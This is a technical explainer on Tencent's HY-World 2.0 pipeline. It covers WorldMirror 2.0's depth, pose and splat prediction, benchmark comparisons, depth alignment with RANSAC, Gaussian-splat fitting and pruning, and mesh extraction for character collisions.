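WorldMirror 2.0 gets different inputs when it reconstructs a real scene than when it helps generate a new one. Someone who takes forty photographs of a living room usually has no record of where the camera was for each one, so the model has to estimate the camera poses as well as the depth. In the generation pipeline, WorldNav has already planned the poses. The software passes them to WorldMirror 2.0 with a selection of keyframes and some flat views cut from the panorama, and the model returns a depth map and surface normals for each keyframe.

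For this second job, Tencent compared WorldMirror 2.0 with two other feed-forward models, MapAnything and Depth Anything 3 (DA3), using the same camera poses. Tencent presents the results only as pictures, in which WorldMirror 2.0's point clouds fit together best. *HY-World 2.0* says the model still struggles with difficult outdoor scenes, which is one reason a later step adjusts its depth to fit the panorama.

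### One pass through the network

Like version 1.0, WorldMirror 2.0 has about 1.2 billion parameters, and it converts image patches and any camera or depth data the user supplies into tokens in the same way as that version. The medium and high image sizes in Tencent's tests are multiples of 14 pixels, which suggests that each patch is 14 by 14 pixels. If so, a 518 by 378 image becomes 37 × 27 = 999 tokens.

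Forty photographs of the living room make about 40,000 tokens. A transformer processes them with two kinds of attention. Local attention compares tokens within one photograph, and global attention compares tokens across all of them, which lets the model match the arm of the sofa in one picture with the same arm in another. Global attention takes much more computation because it compares 1.6 billion pairs of tokens here, versus 40 million for local attention.

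Separate output networks, called heads, then turn the processed tokens into the same five results as in version 1.0: points, depth maps, surface normals, camera data and splats. Depth and camera data already determine each pixel's 3D position, but the model also predicts these positions directly as points, and the two sets of positions can differ slightly.

### Positions that work at any resolution

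The transformer needs the position of each patch in its image. WorldMirror 1.0 numbered the rows and columns 0, 1, 2 and so on, and used the rotary position embedding described in the previous section, which makes attention depend on the difference between two positions. If a model trains on images 8 patches wide, the largest difference between columns is 7. In an image 16 patches wide, the difference can be 15, and the model has not been trained on differences above 7.

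WorldMirror 2.0 instead gives patch i in a row of n patches the position

x = (2i + 1) / n − 1

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. Rows and columns each get their own scale.

| Patches | First position | Last position | Gap between neighbours | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 16 | −0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.125 | 1.875 |

All but the outermost two of the 16 positions lie between positions the model was trained on, and those two extend beyond the old range by only 0.0625, a quarter of the gap between neighbours on the coarser grid. All positions stay between −1 and 1 however large the image is. The tradeoff is that a given difference in position now corresponds to a fixed share of the image rather than a fixed number of patches, so two points half an image apart always differ by 1.

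Tencent took this idea from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. In Tencent's tests, the encoding for the centre of an image stayed nearly the same at different resolutions, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while the old encoding drifted.

### Correcting depth with surface normals

WorldMirror 1.0 learned depth and surface normals separately, so its depth map could contain ripples on a wall that its normals showed as flat. Version 2.0 adds a depth-to-normal loss, which penalises this during training. The software lifts the predicted depth map into 3D points P, as in the first section, and calculates the direction each surface faces:

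N = normalise(∂P/∂u × ∂P/∂v)

Here u and v are the pixel's column and row, and "normalise" scales the result to length 1. In practice, the software compares each point with its neighbours in four directions and combines the answers. The loss is the average angle between N and the target normal N*:

L = average of arccos(N · N*)

Small depth errors tilt normals sharply, so the new loss is very sensitive to bumps. It doesn't penalize an error in overall scale, because a room that is 10 per cent too small has the same normals as the correct one.

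For synthetic scenes, the target normals come from the exact depth. Real datasets often have noisy or missing depth, so Tencent uses a teacher model that estimates normals from one image at a time. Estimates of normals are more likely to agree across photographs than estimates of depth, because a normal contains no distance. A teacher that estimated depth might put a wall at 3 metres in one photograph and 3.2 in the next, and the point cloud would then contain two walls.

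### Marking pixels without a usable depth

Some pixels have no reliable depth, such as those showing sky, glass or the boundary between a sofa and the wall behind it. WorldMirror 1.0 learned a confidence value for each pixel, and users had to choose a cut-off. Version 2.0 has an extra head that predicts the probability p that a pixel's depth is valid. Its training loss for one pixel is

L = −[m · log p + (1 − m) · log(1 − p)]

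where m is 1 for a valid pixel and 0 for an invalid one. If the model gives a patch of sky a 90 per cent chance of being valid, the loss is 2.3. At 10 per cent, it is only 0.1.

For synthetic scenes, the renderer supplies exact labels. For real images, Tencent masks out sky, extreme depths and sharp jumps in depth as invalid. The edge of a real object, such as a sofa, also produces a sharp jump, so the mask may trim a thin border from it.

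### Fitting the training images into memory

WorldMirror 1.0 chose the size and number of training images independently. Each GPU needed enough memory for the largest images in the largest number, a combination that rarely came up, so much of the memory usually stood empty. Version 2.0 chooses the image size first and then calculates how many images fit:

N_max = min(N_cap, ⌊T_max / t⌋)

Here t is the number of tokens per image, T_max is the token budget for one GPU, N_cap is a fixed limit on the number of images, and the brackets mean rounding down. Tencent gives 25,000 tokens and 48 images as example settings. With 14-pixel patches, the token budget would fit nine images of 500,000 pixels each, or 25 images of 518 by 378 pixels. It would fit 98 images of 50,000 pixels each, but the fixed limit reduces that to 48. The software picks a random number of images up to this maximum and fills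 any remaining space with images from other scenes.

Training has three stages:

1. The model learns all the geometry outputs from the labels that come with each dataset.
2. Tencent adds the depth-to-normal loss and increases the share of synthetic scenes, which now include its own Unreal Engine renderings.
3. Tencent freezes the rest of the network and trains only the splat head, which starts from the depth head's weights.

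### Accuracy on known scenes

Tencent tested the model on indoor scenes from 7-Scenes and NRGBD and on small objects from DTU. Accuracy is the average distance from a predicted point to the nearest true point. Completeness is the average distance from a true point to the nearest predicted one, so it rises when part of a surface is missing. Lower is better for both. WorldMirror 1.0 started from the VGGT network, and π³ is a later competing model. Medium resolution is 518 by 378 pixels, and high is 1,036 by 756.

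| Model | 7-Scenes: accuracy | Completeness | NRGBD: accuracy | Completeness | DTU: accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT, medium | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 1.338 | 1.896 |
| π³, medium | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 1.198 | 1.849 |
| WorldMirror 1.0, medium | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 1.017 | 1.780 |
| WorldMirror 1.0, high | 0.079 | 0.087 | 0.077 | 0.093 | 2.271 | 2.113 |
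| WorldMirror 2.0, medium | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 1.005 | 1.892 |
| WorldMirror 2.0, high | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.845 | 1.904 |
| WorldMirror 2.0, high, with camera data and depth | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.554 | 0.771 |

Version 2.0 avoids the sharp drop in quality that version 1.0 shows at high resolution. At medium resolution it improves less on version 1.0, and its completeness is slightly worse on NRGBD and DTU. *HY-World 2.0* says that even version 1.0 beats all the other models at medium resolution, but π³ has much lower errors than either version on NRGBD. The paper also says that version 2.0 does as well or better at high resolution than at medium on every benchmark, but its accuracy gets worse on both sets of indoor scenes.

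The last row shows that the optional inputs cut the accuracy error on 7-Scenes from 0.037 to 0.012, partly because the model receives depth maps, which already contain much of the geometry it has to recover. Depth from a phone's sensor would also help, though probably less, because those measurements contain errors. In Tencent's tests, WorldMirror 2.0 did better than MapAnything and Pow3R, two models that accept similar inputs, with every combination of inputs.

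The clearest improvement at ordinary resolution is in surface normals. At medium resolution, the average error on ScanNet, a set of indoor scans, fell from 13.8 to 12.3 degrees, compared with 16.0 for the best specialised model. Errors also fell from 15.1 to 13.9 degrees on NYUv2 and from 16.6 to 14.2 on iBims-1, the other two datasets. Adding normal labels and the depth-to-normal loss would be expected to reduce these errors, but Tencent tested only the finished versions, so the results don't separate the effects of individual changes.

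### Camera poses and depth

To score camera poses on RealEstate10K, a collection of video tours of homes, the software measures the error in the angle and direction between the two cameras for each pair of images. AUC@30 averages the share of pairs below each error threshold from 0 to 30 degrees. A pair off by 6 degrees passes four fifths of the thresholds, so it contributes 80 per cent. Relative depth error is the average error as a share of the true distance.

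| Model | AUC@30 (higher is better) | Relative depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT, medium | 77.62 | 0.256 |
| π³, medium | 85.90 | 0.151 |
| WorldMirror 1.0, medium | 86.13 | 0.178 |
| WorldMirror 1.0, high | 66.29 | 0.195 |
| WorldMirror 2.0, medium | 86.48 | 0.167 |
| WorldMirror 2.0, high | 86.89 | 0.162 |

At high resolution, AUC@30 for camera poses rises from 66.29 in version 1.0 to 86.89 in version 2.0. If errors above 30 degrees count as 30, the average error falls from about 10 degrees to about 4. But version 1.0 scores 86.13 at medium resolution, so for someone who could shrink the photographs first, the gain is less than one point. π³ still has the lowest relative depth error.

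Normalised positions may not explain all of the improvement at high resolution, because version 2.0 was also trained on larger images, of up to 500,000 pixels rather than version 1.0's 250,000. The high-resolution test images have about 783,000 pixels, which is above both limits but much closer to version 2.0's. The *HY-World 2.0* model card lists only the range from 50,000 to 500,000 pixels, but Tencent's pictures suggest that the model still works far outside its training conditions. With 32 square images 1,036 pixels wide, about seven times the example token budget, version 2.0's point cloud stays intact while version 1.0's falls apart.

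### Independent tests of the geometry

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *HABI-12K*, tested nine feed-forward models on 117 computer-generated scenes, mostly rooms and indoor public places. The models received only images, and the researchers knew the exact depth and camera poses. These are the results for six of the models with 16 images per scene:

| Model | Relative depth error | Camera position error (metres) | AUC@30 |
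|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.0423 | 0.087 | 95.3 |
| DA3 | 0.0482 | 0.250 | 86.5 |
| π³ | 0.0632 | 0.247 | 88.9 |
| WorldMirror 2.0 | 0.0648 | 0.387 | 82.4 |
| VGGT | 0.0840 | 0.576 | 72.9 |
| MapAnything | 0.1346 | 0.226 | 85.2 |

WorldMirror 2.0 came fourth of the nine on depth and sixth on AUC@30. Its estimated camera positions were off by 39 centimetres, compared with 9 for VGGT-Ω. Weak pose estimation matters more for reconstructing a real home from photographs than for the generation pipeline, where the poses are already known and the model mainly estimates depth.

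*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading model, which appeared a month after WorldMirror 2.0. The team trained it on about 4 million labelled scenes and videos, more than 15 times as many as VGGT used, and on 18 million unlabelled videos. To reduce the computing resources this required, they gave each image 16 extra tokens for information about the whole scene. In a quarter of the global attention layers, images exchange information only through these tokens, which caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

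VGGT-Ω also removes most of the output heads. It outputs only depth and cameras, but its training still penalises errors in the 3D points calculated from them. The paper reports that this works nearly as well as separate heads and uses much less memory. Tencent's depth-to-normal loss works on the same principle, although WorldMirror 2.0 keeps its separate heads. WorldMirror 2.0 is more versatile than VGGT-Ω because it also outputs normals and splats and can use known camera poses.

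Model size probably doesn't explain the gap. *SpatialBench* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) lists VGGT-Ω at 1.14 billion parameters, slightly fewer than WorldMirror. The benchmark covers 41 models on 19 datasets but includes only version 1.0 of WorldMirror. Models trained on more data generally did better, but label quality mattered more. All the models had trouble with video from head-mounted cameras, and especially from cameras on robot wrists, because training sets contain so little of it.

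*Refin3R* (2026) adds a 3D refinement branch to an existing feed-forward model to correct its geometry after the first pass. On ScanNet++, a set of indoor scans, this raised DA3's score at a 5-centimetre error threshold from 6.9 to 67.2 per cent. The gain suggests that a single pass can leave considerable errors even in a good model, though it doesn't show how much WorldMirror 2.0 would benefit.

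### The splats got worse at medium resolution

WorldMirror 2.0's splats let a user render the room from new positions immediately. Tencent compared views rendered this way with images from RealEstate10K and DL3DV, two collections of real scenes.

| Model | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldMirror 1.0, medium | 21.34 | 0.709 | 0.181 |
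| WorldMirror 1.0, high | 17.78 | 0.659 | 0.379 |
| WorldMirror 2.0, medium | 20.07 | 0.680 | 0.186 |
| WorldMirror 2.0, high | 19.98 | 0.726 | 0.235 |

At medium resolution, version 2.0 is worse on all three measures. Its PSNR is 1.27 decibels lower, which means the typical pixel error grew from 8.6 to 9.9 per cent of the full brightness range. *HY-World 2.0* points to the stable PSNR across resolutions and the high SSIM score, but doesn't discuss this loss. The lower quality affects only reconstruction from photographs or video, because the generation pipeline fits its own splats.

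The splats still do fairly well in outside tests. *InfiniSplat v2* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on six datasets with 4, 8 or 16 images per scene. Without camera poses, WorldMirror 2.0 had an average LPIPS (lower is better) of 0.376, the best among existing methods, while the paper's new method scored 0.303. With poses, WorldMirror 2.0 scored 0.352, behind ReSplat (0.333) and the new method (0.247).

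Hu and colleagues use two copies of DA3. They freeze one, which supplies the geometry, and train part of the other to predict the splats' size, rotation, opacity and colour. In its last training stage, Tencent trains only the splat head. When Hu and colleagues restricted their own model in this way, LPIPS worsened from 0.207 to 0.261 on DTU but barely changed on ETH3D, another set of real scenes. Letting the geometry change made the images worse on both datasets, which supports Tencent's decision to freeze it.

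Members of Tencent's team have since worked on replacing WorldMirror 2.0's splat prediction. In *SplatAnything*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such models have difficulty predicting the right splat size. Neighbouring pixels produce splats roughly D/f apart, where D is the depth and f is the focal length in pixels. The surface has holes if the splats are too small for this spacing and looks blurred if they are too large.

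WorldMirror 2.0 scales each scene by the average distance of its points, which doesn't make the spacing consistent. If a wall is 3 metres away and the average distance is also 3 metres, its scaled distance is 1. With a focal length of 525 pixels, the splats are 1/525 apart, but at 1,050 pixels they are only half as far apart. Yu and colleagues found that the typical spacing varied by up to 4.5 times between types of scene. They instead divide all distances by

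s = median(D / f)

so that the typical spacing is always 1. They kept WorldMirror 2.0's geometry frozen and trained a second copy of its main network, with a new head, to predict the splats. The result scored better than WorldMirror 2.0 on two image-similarity measures across all seven datasets.

The tests by Wu and colleagues support this. With 16 images and no camera data, SplatAnything reached a PSNR of 21.75, compared with 21.01 for WorldMirror 2.0. With known poses and intrinsics, the scores were 24.30 and 22.84. The tests are also independent evidence that WorldMirror 2.0 makes good use of camera data, which raised its PSNR by 1.8 to 2.0 decibels whether it had 2, 4, 8 or 16 images. DA3's score fell when it received camera data with only two images.

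### Speed, memory and long videos

Tencent measured the model's speed on Nvidia H20 data-centre GPUs with images of 518 by 378 pixels.

| Set-up | 32 images | 128 images | 256 images | Memory per GPU, 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 32-bit numbers | 2.45 s | 18.00 s | Out of memory | 59.26 GB |
| One GPU, mostly 16-bit numbers | 2.11 s | 16.96 s | 56.96 s | 41.73 GB |
| Four GPUs, 32-bit numbers | 1.09 s | 6.27 s | Out of memory | 61.53 GB |
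| Four GPUs, mostly 16-bit numbers, divided weights | 0.93 s | 5.60 s | 17.52 s | 42.71 GB |

With several GPUs, the software splits the tokens among them for the transformer, then gives each GPU complete images for the output heads. This is probably why the model card requires at least as many images as GPUs. For 128 images, four GPUs and the other changes cut the time from 18.00 to 5.60 seconds.

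Adding GPUs saves time but hardly any memory on each one. The whole memory reduction comes from using 16-bit numbers, and a single GPU using them needs slightly less memory than each of the four. Splitting the model's weights across the four GPUs saves only about 1.8 GB on each, because the 1.2 billion parameters take up 2.4 GB in 16-bit form. Processing the images uses most of the memory.

Forty photographs of a living room should therefore take between two and six seconds on one of these GPUs. Video is harder to process because a one-minute clip at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, and 256 frames need about 75 GB on one GPU. Using two frames a second would reduce the clip to 120 images, which is manageable for a room but may leave too little overlap between frames if the camera moves quickly.

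Peng and colleagues found the same limit in most models that compare all images at once. These models, including WorldMirror 1.0, ran out of memory on the longest sequences, even with 140 GB. Models that process a video in sections or keep a limited memory of earlier frames could finish these sequences, but their depth estimates were generally less accurate.

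## Assembling the views into one 3D scene

In the last stage of generation, HY-World 2.0 combines the courtyard's panorama and keyframes into one 3D scene. The *HY-World 2.0* model card lists two programs for this, one that prepares the depth maps, normals and cameras, and another that fits and exports the splats.

### Why the depth maps don't fit the panorama

WorldMirror 2.0 supplies depth maps and surface normals for a sample of the keyframes. The scale of these depth maps doesn't match that of the panorama's point cloud, whose depths came from a different model, MoGe-2. *HY-World 2.0* reports that the mismatch remains even though the planned camera positions specify how far the camera moved between views, which should determine the scale. If the software combined the two sets of depths without rescaling them, the courtyard wall might appear twice, at 10 metres in the panorama's points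 and at 5 metres in the keyframes'.

The panorama's point cloud serves as the reference. The software projects it into each keyframe's camera, which gives a guide depth wherever a point lands, and compares this with WorldMirror 2.0's depth for the same pixel. It trusts a pixel only if it meets all of these conditions:

- WorldMirror 2.0 has enough confidence in its depth, and the pixel isn't a stray one at the edge of an object.
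- The guide has a valid depth there, again away from edges.
- The surface normals from the two sources differ by no more than 90 degrees.
- The two depths don't disagree much more than they do elsewhere in the image.
- The pixel doesn't show sky, which SAM3 identifies.

The test on normals matters when the camera is behind the car. The panorama has no points for the far doors, so the near doors show through. The near doors face the middle of the courtyard and the far doors face the camera, so their normals differ by about 180 degrees and the software ignores those pixels. Otherwise it would match the far doors to the near ones, almost 1.8 metres away. The test for unusual disagreement helps where parts of the wall are visible through gaps between the car's points.

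### Fitting a scale and a shift

For each keyframe, the software looks for one scale γ and one shift β that bring WorldMirror 2.0's depths into line with the guide:

aligned depth = γ · predicted depth + β

Suppose the predicted depths at two trusted pixels are 2 and 4, and the guide depths are 5 and 9. The scale is (9 − 5) ÷ (4 − 2) = 2, and the shift is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. A pixel with a predicted depth of 3 then gets an aligned depth of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, even if the guide has no point there. The same calculation can place the car's far doors using the paving and wall around them.

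A real keyframe has thousands of trusted pixels, and some are wrong. Suppose the example has two more pixels. One has a predicted depth of 5 and a guide depth of 11. The other has a predicted depth of 3 and a guide depth of 12, because its guide depth belongs to a wall behind the correct surface. An ordinary least-squares fit to all four pixels gives a scale of 1.5 and a shift of 4, which converts a predicted depth of 3 to 8.5 instead of 7.

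Tencent avoids this with RANSAC (random sample consensus). The method picks a few pixels at random, fits a line to them and counts how many other pixels fall close to it. After many tries, it keeps the line that fits the most pixels. In the example, a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 fit three of the four pixels exactly, while any line through the bad pixel fits only two.

In practice, Tencent fits the line to inverse depth (1 divided by the depth), because this aligns nearby objects better. An error of 10 centimetres changes the inverse depth almost a hundred times as much at 2 metres as at 20 metres, so errors on the car affect the fit far more than errors on the distant rooftops. Fitting the first two pixels above this way gives a scale of 16/45 and a shift of 1/45, which convert a predicted depth of 3 to 7.1 instead of 7.

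### Correcting frames with a bad fit

RANSAC can still fail if a keyframe has very few trusted pixels, so the software compares the fits across the whole scene. It takes nine depths spread evenly over the scene's range, applies each keyframe's fit to them, and finds the median result for each depth. It then scores every keyframe by its largest relative deviation from these medians. The software compares the resulting depths rather than the scales and shifts themselves because a higher scale can partly cancel a lower shift.

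For example, if the nine depths run from 1 to 9 metres and most keyframes have a scale of 2 and a shift of 1, the median fit maps 1 metre to 3 metres and 9 metres to 19 metres. A keyframe with a scale of 3 and the same shift would map them to 4 and 28 metres. These differ from the median fit by 33 and 47 per cent, so the keyframe's score is 47 per cent.

The software treats any keyframe above the 90th percentile of these scores as an outlier and gives it the scale and shift of the nearest good keyframe on the same route. If every keyframe on a route is an outlier, the software discards all of that route's depth maps. This rule flags about a tenth of the keyframes in every scene. When all the fits are good, the rule does little harm because the replacements are nearly the same as the originals. But if a fifth of the fits are bad, about half of the bad ones remain.

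### A slower method that bends the views

Scaling and shifting a depth map can stretch or move the whole map, but can't straighten a wall that the generator drew slightly bent. Höllein and Nießner (2026) argue in *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* that video models can't be perfectly consistent, and they correct such distortions during reconstruction. Tencent calls their method video2world.

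It starts with depth maps from Depth Anything 3 and adds one frame at a time to a growing point cloud. For each frame, a small neural network learns a separate rotation and movement for every point. The main quantity it tries to reduce is the average of

((p − q) · n)²

where p is the moved point, q is the nearest point already in the cloud, and n is the surface normal at q. This measures distance from the surface, so a point can slide along a wall freely but not float in front of it. A second term makes neighbouring points move in similar ways. Nearest points are a poor guide when two copies of a surface are more than a few centimetres apart, so the method also matches features between the images themselves. A final pass adjusts all the frames together.

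Höllein and Nießner then fit splats to the straightened cloud. The original pictures are still distorted, so before comparing the splats with each picture, their software bends a temporary copy to match that picture's distortion, while the stored scene stays straight.

Höllein and Nießner needed 25 minutes to align 50 images with video2world on one Nvidia A6000 GPU. When Tencent ran it on 300 images from WorldStereo 2.0, the most that fitted in an H20's memory, it took about 5 hours per scene. Tencent's own alignment took less than 2 minutes. Hardware may explain part of the gap, because Tencent normally spreads WorldMirror 2.0 over several GPUs, whereas video2world is hard to divide up. But fitting one straight line per image also takes far less computation than calculating a separate movement for every point.

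Tencent judged the quality from pictures, which show similar point clouds from both methods and sharper splats from its own. *HY-World 2.0* argues that WorldStereo 2.0's images are consistent enough to make the bending unnecessary. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the generator. Höllein and Nießner tested moving each frame as a rigid block, without bending it, on four scenes generated by SEVA. Their score for how well colours match between neighbouring rendered frames fell from 86.88 to 64.93. SEVA's rotation error in Tencent's camera test was over three times WorldStereo 2.0's. Tencent gives no colour-matching scores for WorldStereo 2.0's images.

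Neither method can repair a change in content. In one of Höllein and Nießner's examples, the camera returns to a place and shows a street lamp that wasn't there before. Their method aligns the lamp across several frames and makes it a permanent part of the scene.

### From points to splats

The software converts the aligned depth maps into 3D points, adds the panorama's points and thins out the result. Each remaining point becomes the centre of a splat, whose shape is

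Σ = R · S · Sᵀ · Rᵀ

S holds the splat's size along each of its three axes, R is its rotation, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the ellipsoid. The optimiser adjusts S and R because they always produce a valid ellipsoid, while an arbitrary change to Σ might not.

In the original splatting method, a splat's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which reproduces reflections. This normally takes 48 numbers per splat. Tencent instead gives each splat a fixed colour, which takes only three, for red, green and blue. The saving is useful, but the main benefit is more stable colours. Suppose WorldStereo 2.0 makes the car door slightly greener in one keyframe than in another. With view-dependent colour, the optimiser can match both pictures by making the door change colour as the viewer moves, and the door may then look an odd shade from a third direction. Tencent saw such colour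 artefacts in new views. Höllein and Nießner use view-dependent colour for shiny scenes, but they first freeze the cameras and the splats' positions, because otherwise the optimiser uses the extra freedom to fit the generator's mistakes.

With plain colour, a highlight on a car's paintwork stays in the same place as the viewer walks past. Tencent found hardly any effects that change with viewing angle in its generated scenes, so using plain colour makes little difference to them.

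The starting points are also unevenly spread. The sky and bare walls have far more than they need, but thinning the cloud evenly leaves too few for fine detail such as the car's wheels. The standard remedy is to add splats during the fit. Where the optimiser keeps getting a strong signal to move splats, it copies small ones and splits large ones.

This restores the detail but also creates floaters, mostly from the sky. The sky has no depth map, so a new blue splat can sit 5 metres from the camera and still match the picture. Tencent therefore separates the sky points at the start and lets only the other points multiply.

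### Learning which splats to remove

Growth leaves millions of splats, many of which add almost nothing. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *MaskGaussian*, give every splat a probability of existing, which the optimiser learns along with its colour and shape. At each training step, the software randomly decides which splats to include. A splat's mask M is 1 if the software includes it and 0 if it doesn't. The blending formula from the first section becomes

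C = Σ Mₖ · cₖ · aₖ · Tₖ

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ · (1 − Mₖ · aₖ)

where cₖ and aₖ are a splat's colour and effective opacity, as before, and Tₖ is the share of light that gets past the splats in front of it, starting at T₁ = 1.

For example, a dark splat with opacity 0.6 and brightness 0.2 might sit in front of a pale one with opacity 0.5 and brightness 0.9.

| Splats included | Front splat adds | Back splat adds | Pixel brightness | Light left over |
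|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Back only | 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Front only | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

The optimiser has to update a splat's probability even when the splat is missing from the picture. It can do this because the formula also determines how much the pixel would change if the splat came back:

change = aₖ · Tₖ · (cₖ − B)

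B is the colour that the splats behind would produce on their own. For the front splat, the result is 0.6 × 1 × (0.2 − 0.45) = −0.15, which is the drop from 0.45 to 0.30 in the table. The front splat's probability rises if the training picture has a brightness of 0.30 at this pixel, because the splat is needed to match it, and falls if the brightness is 0.45.

Earlier methods multiplied the splat's opacity or size by the mask. The renderer then skipped any masked splat, so the splat got no updates while the rest of the scene changed around it. When it next appeared, it fitted badly, and the optimiser soon removed it for good. Liu and colleagues compared their formula with one that multiplied the opacity by the mask. On the real scenes of MipNeRF360, theirs reached a PSNR of 27.42 with 1.17 million splats, while the other reached 27.37 with 1.84 million.

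Something also has to push the number of splats down. The training loss includes

L_mask = λ · (average of all the masks)²

where λ sets the strength. Squaring the average makes the pressure strongest when most splats are present, and it eases off as their number falls. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better than penalising the plain average.

In their version, the software draws each splat's mask ten times at regular intervals and permanently deletes the splat if every draw is 0. At each check, a splat with a 50 per cent chance of existing has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being deleted, while one with a 1 per cent chance of existing has a 90 per cent chance of being deleted. On three collections of real scenes, this removed between 62 and 75 per cent of the splats. PSNR fell by only 0.02 decibels on two of the collections and rose slightly on the third.

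### What the optimiser tries to match

The mask penalty is one of four terms in Tencent's training loss:

L = L_colour + L_geometry + L_shape + L_mask

**Colour.** The software renders the splats from a training camera and compares the result with the picture from that position, either a keyframe or a flat view cut from the panorama. The comparison combines the average difference per pixel with SSIM and LPIPS, the two similarity scores from the section on WorldStereo 2.0. *HY-World 2.0* lists SSIM itself as a quantity to minimise, which would reward dissimilar pictures, so the code presumably uses 1 − SSIM.

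**Geometry.** Matching colours alone would allow splats at the wrong distance, so the software also renders a depth map and compares it with the aligned one. To save time, it makes this comparison only for the sampled keyframes. It also calculates normals from the rendered depth and compares them with MoGe-2's estimates. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.015 for an error of 10 degrees and 0.5 for 60 degrees. Normals need no alignment, so the software can use them for every frame.

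The third term constrains the shape of the splats by penalising very long, sharp ones. These may match the training pictures but stick out like needles when seen from the side.

### A quarter of the splats for nearly the same pictures

Tencent tested the parts of this process on ten scenes, with 20 validation views for each.

| Method | Splats | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
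|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the full point cloud | 6.000 million | 25.176 | 0.751 | 0.209 |
| Evenly thinned point cloud | 1.000 million | 24.504 | 0.720 | 0.276 |
| Thinned, with growth | 5.254 million | 25.158 | 0.750 | 0.210 |
| Thinned, with growth and MaskGaussian | 1.383 million | 25.017 | 0.747 | 0.216 |
| As above, but no growth in the sky | 1.381 million | 25.023 | 0.747 | 0.215 |

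The final version has 77 per cent fewer splats than the first, and its PSNR is only 0.15 decibels lower. The typical pixel error rises from about 5.5 to 5.6 per cent of the brightness range, a difference nobody is likely to notice. If each splat is stored as fourteen 32-bit numbers, the scene would shrink from 336 to 77 megabytes before compression.

The benefit comes from choosing which splats to keep. Uniform thinning alone leaves a similar number of splats, but LPIPS rises by 32 per cent because detailed areas lose splats they need. However, Tencent didn't try MaskGaussian on the full point cloud without growth, so it isn't clear that thinning the cloud and growing it again is necessary.

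Preventing training from adding new Gaussians in the sky made almost no difference to the scores. It may still remove floaters, as Tencent says, but the scores might not show it, because floaters are easiest to see far from the training cameras and the validation views are probably close to those cameras. MaskGaussian may also have already removed most of the floaters.

Höllein and Nießner avoid PSNR for generated scenes. The generated pictures contradict one another slightly, so a scene can score well by reproducing their errors. This problem matters less in Tencent's test, which compares versions of one method on the same scenes, but a PSNR of 25 still doesn't mean that the courtyard's walls are straight.

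### Extracting the mesh

To make the mesh for collisions and physics, the software first renders a picture and a depth map from every training camera, then merges the depth maps in a 3D grid called a truncated signed distance function (TSDF). Each grid point stores its average distance to the surface:

F = average over cameras of clip(d − z, −τ, τ)

Here z is the grid point's depth from a camera, and d is the depth of the surface the camera sees in that direction. The result is positive in front of the surface and negative behind it. Clipping limits it to a small distance τ, so one surface doesn't disturb others far behind it.

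Suppose two cameras at the same distance from a wall give depths of 3.00 and 3.04 metres. A grid point at 2.98 metres gets the values 0.02 and 0.06, which average 0.04. A grid point at 3.06 metres gets −0.06 and −0.02, which average −0.04. The average passes through zero at 3.02 metres, halfway between the two depths, so the two versions of the wall merge into one.

The marching cubes algorithm then turns the grid into triangles. For each cube of eight neighbouring grid points, it checks which points are in front of the surface and which are behind. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, and a lookup table gives the triangles for each. The algorithm places the triangles' corners at the points on the cube's edges where the value would reach zero. Finally, the software deletes small disconnected pieces, most of which are floaters, and simplifies the mesh so that flat areas use fewer triangles.

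Every step loses some detail. A railing thinner than the grid spacing can fall between the grid points and vanish. Leaves and other partly transparent areas have no single depth, so the rendered depth map may put a surface between the leaves and the wall behind them. Marching cubes tends to round off sharp corners, and simplification flattens small bumps. Deleting disconnected pieces can remove real objects. If a hanging lamp's cord is too thin for the grid, the lamp becomes a separate piece in mid-air and may be deleted with the floaters. The splats still show the lamp and the railing, so a visitor could walk through a railing that looks solid.

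## Exploring, editing and exporting the finished world

A finished HY-World 2.0 scene combines visible splats with an invisible mesh that handles collisions. 李 (2026), in *腾讯发布并开源混元世界模型 2.0 可一键生成3D空间*, reports that this combination makes Tencent's character mode possible. In this mode, a user steers a figure through streets and buildings with no time limit.

### How a character walks through splats

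Games usually treat a walking character as a capsule about as tall and wide as a person. Suppose a player steers the character diagonally into the side of the courtyard's car at 1.5 metres a second. Before moving the capsule, the physics software checks whether it would hit any of the mesh's triangles. If it would, the software removes the part of the movement that points into the surface:

v′ = v − (v · n) · n

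Here v is the requested velocity and n is the triangle's surface normal. If the character is moving at 1.2 metres a second into the car and 0.9 along it, it slides along the car at 0.9 metres a second. The software also checks for ground beneath the capsule, so the character can climb steps and fall off ledges. Then it moves the camera, and the renderer draws the splats from the new position.

These checks don't involve the splats, so the mesh can be much simpler than the picture. *HY-World 2.0* says Tencent simplifies the meshes partly to make scenes load quickly. But if the mesh is 5 centimetres above the visible paving, the character's feet hover by that much, and if it has a hole where the paving looks solid, the character falls through. Tencent shows characters on stairs and inside buildings, but doesn't report how closely the mesh follows the splats.

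The character is normally a mesh, so the renderer has to combine it with the splats. It can draw the character first, then blend in only the splats nearer to the camera. If the character's jacket has a brightness of 0.5, and leaves in front of it add 0.1 and let 60 per cent of its light through, the pixel's brightness is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

### WorldLens, Tencent's renderer

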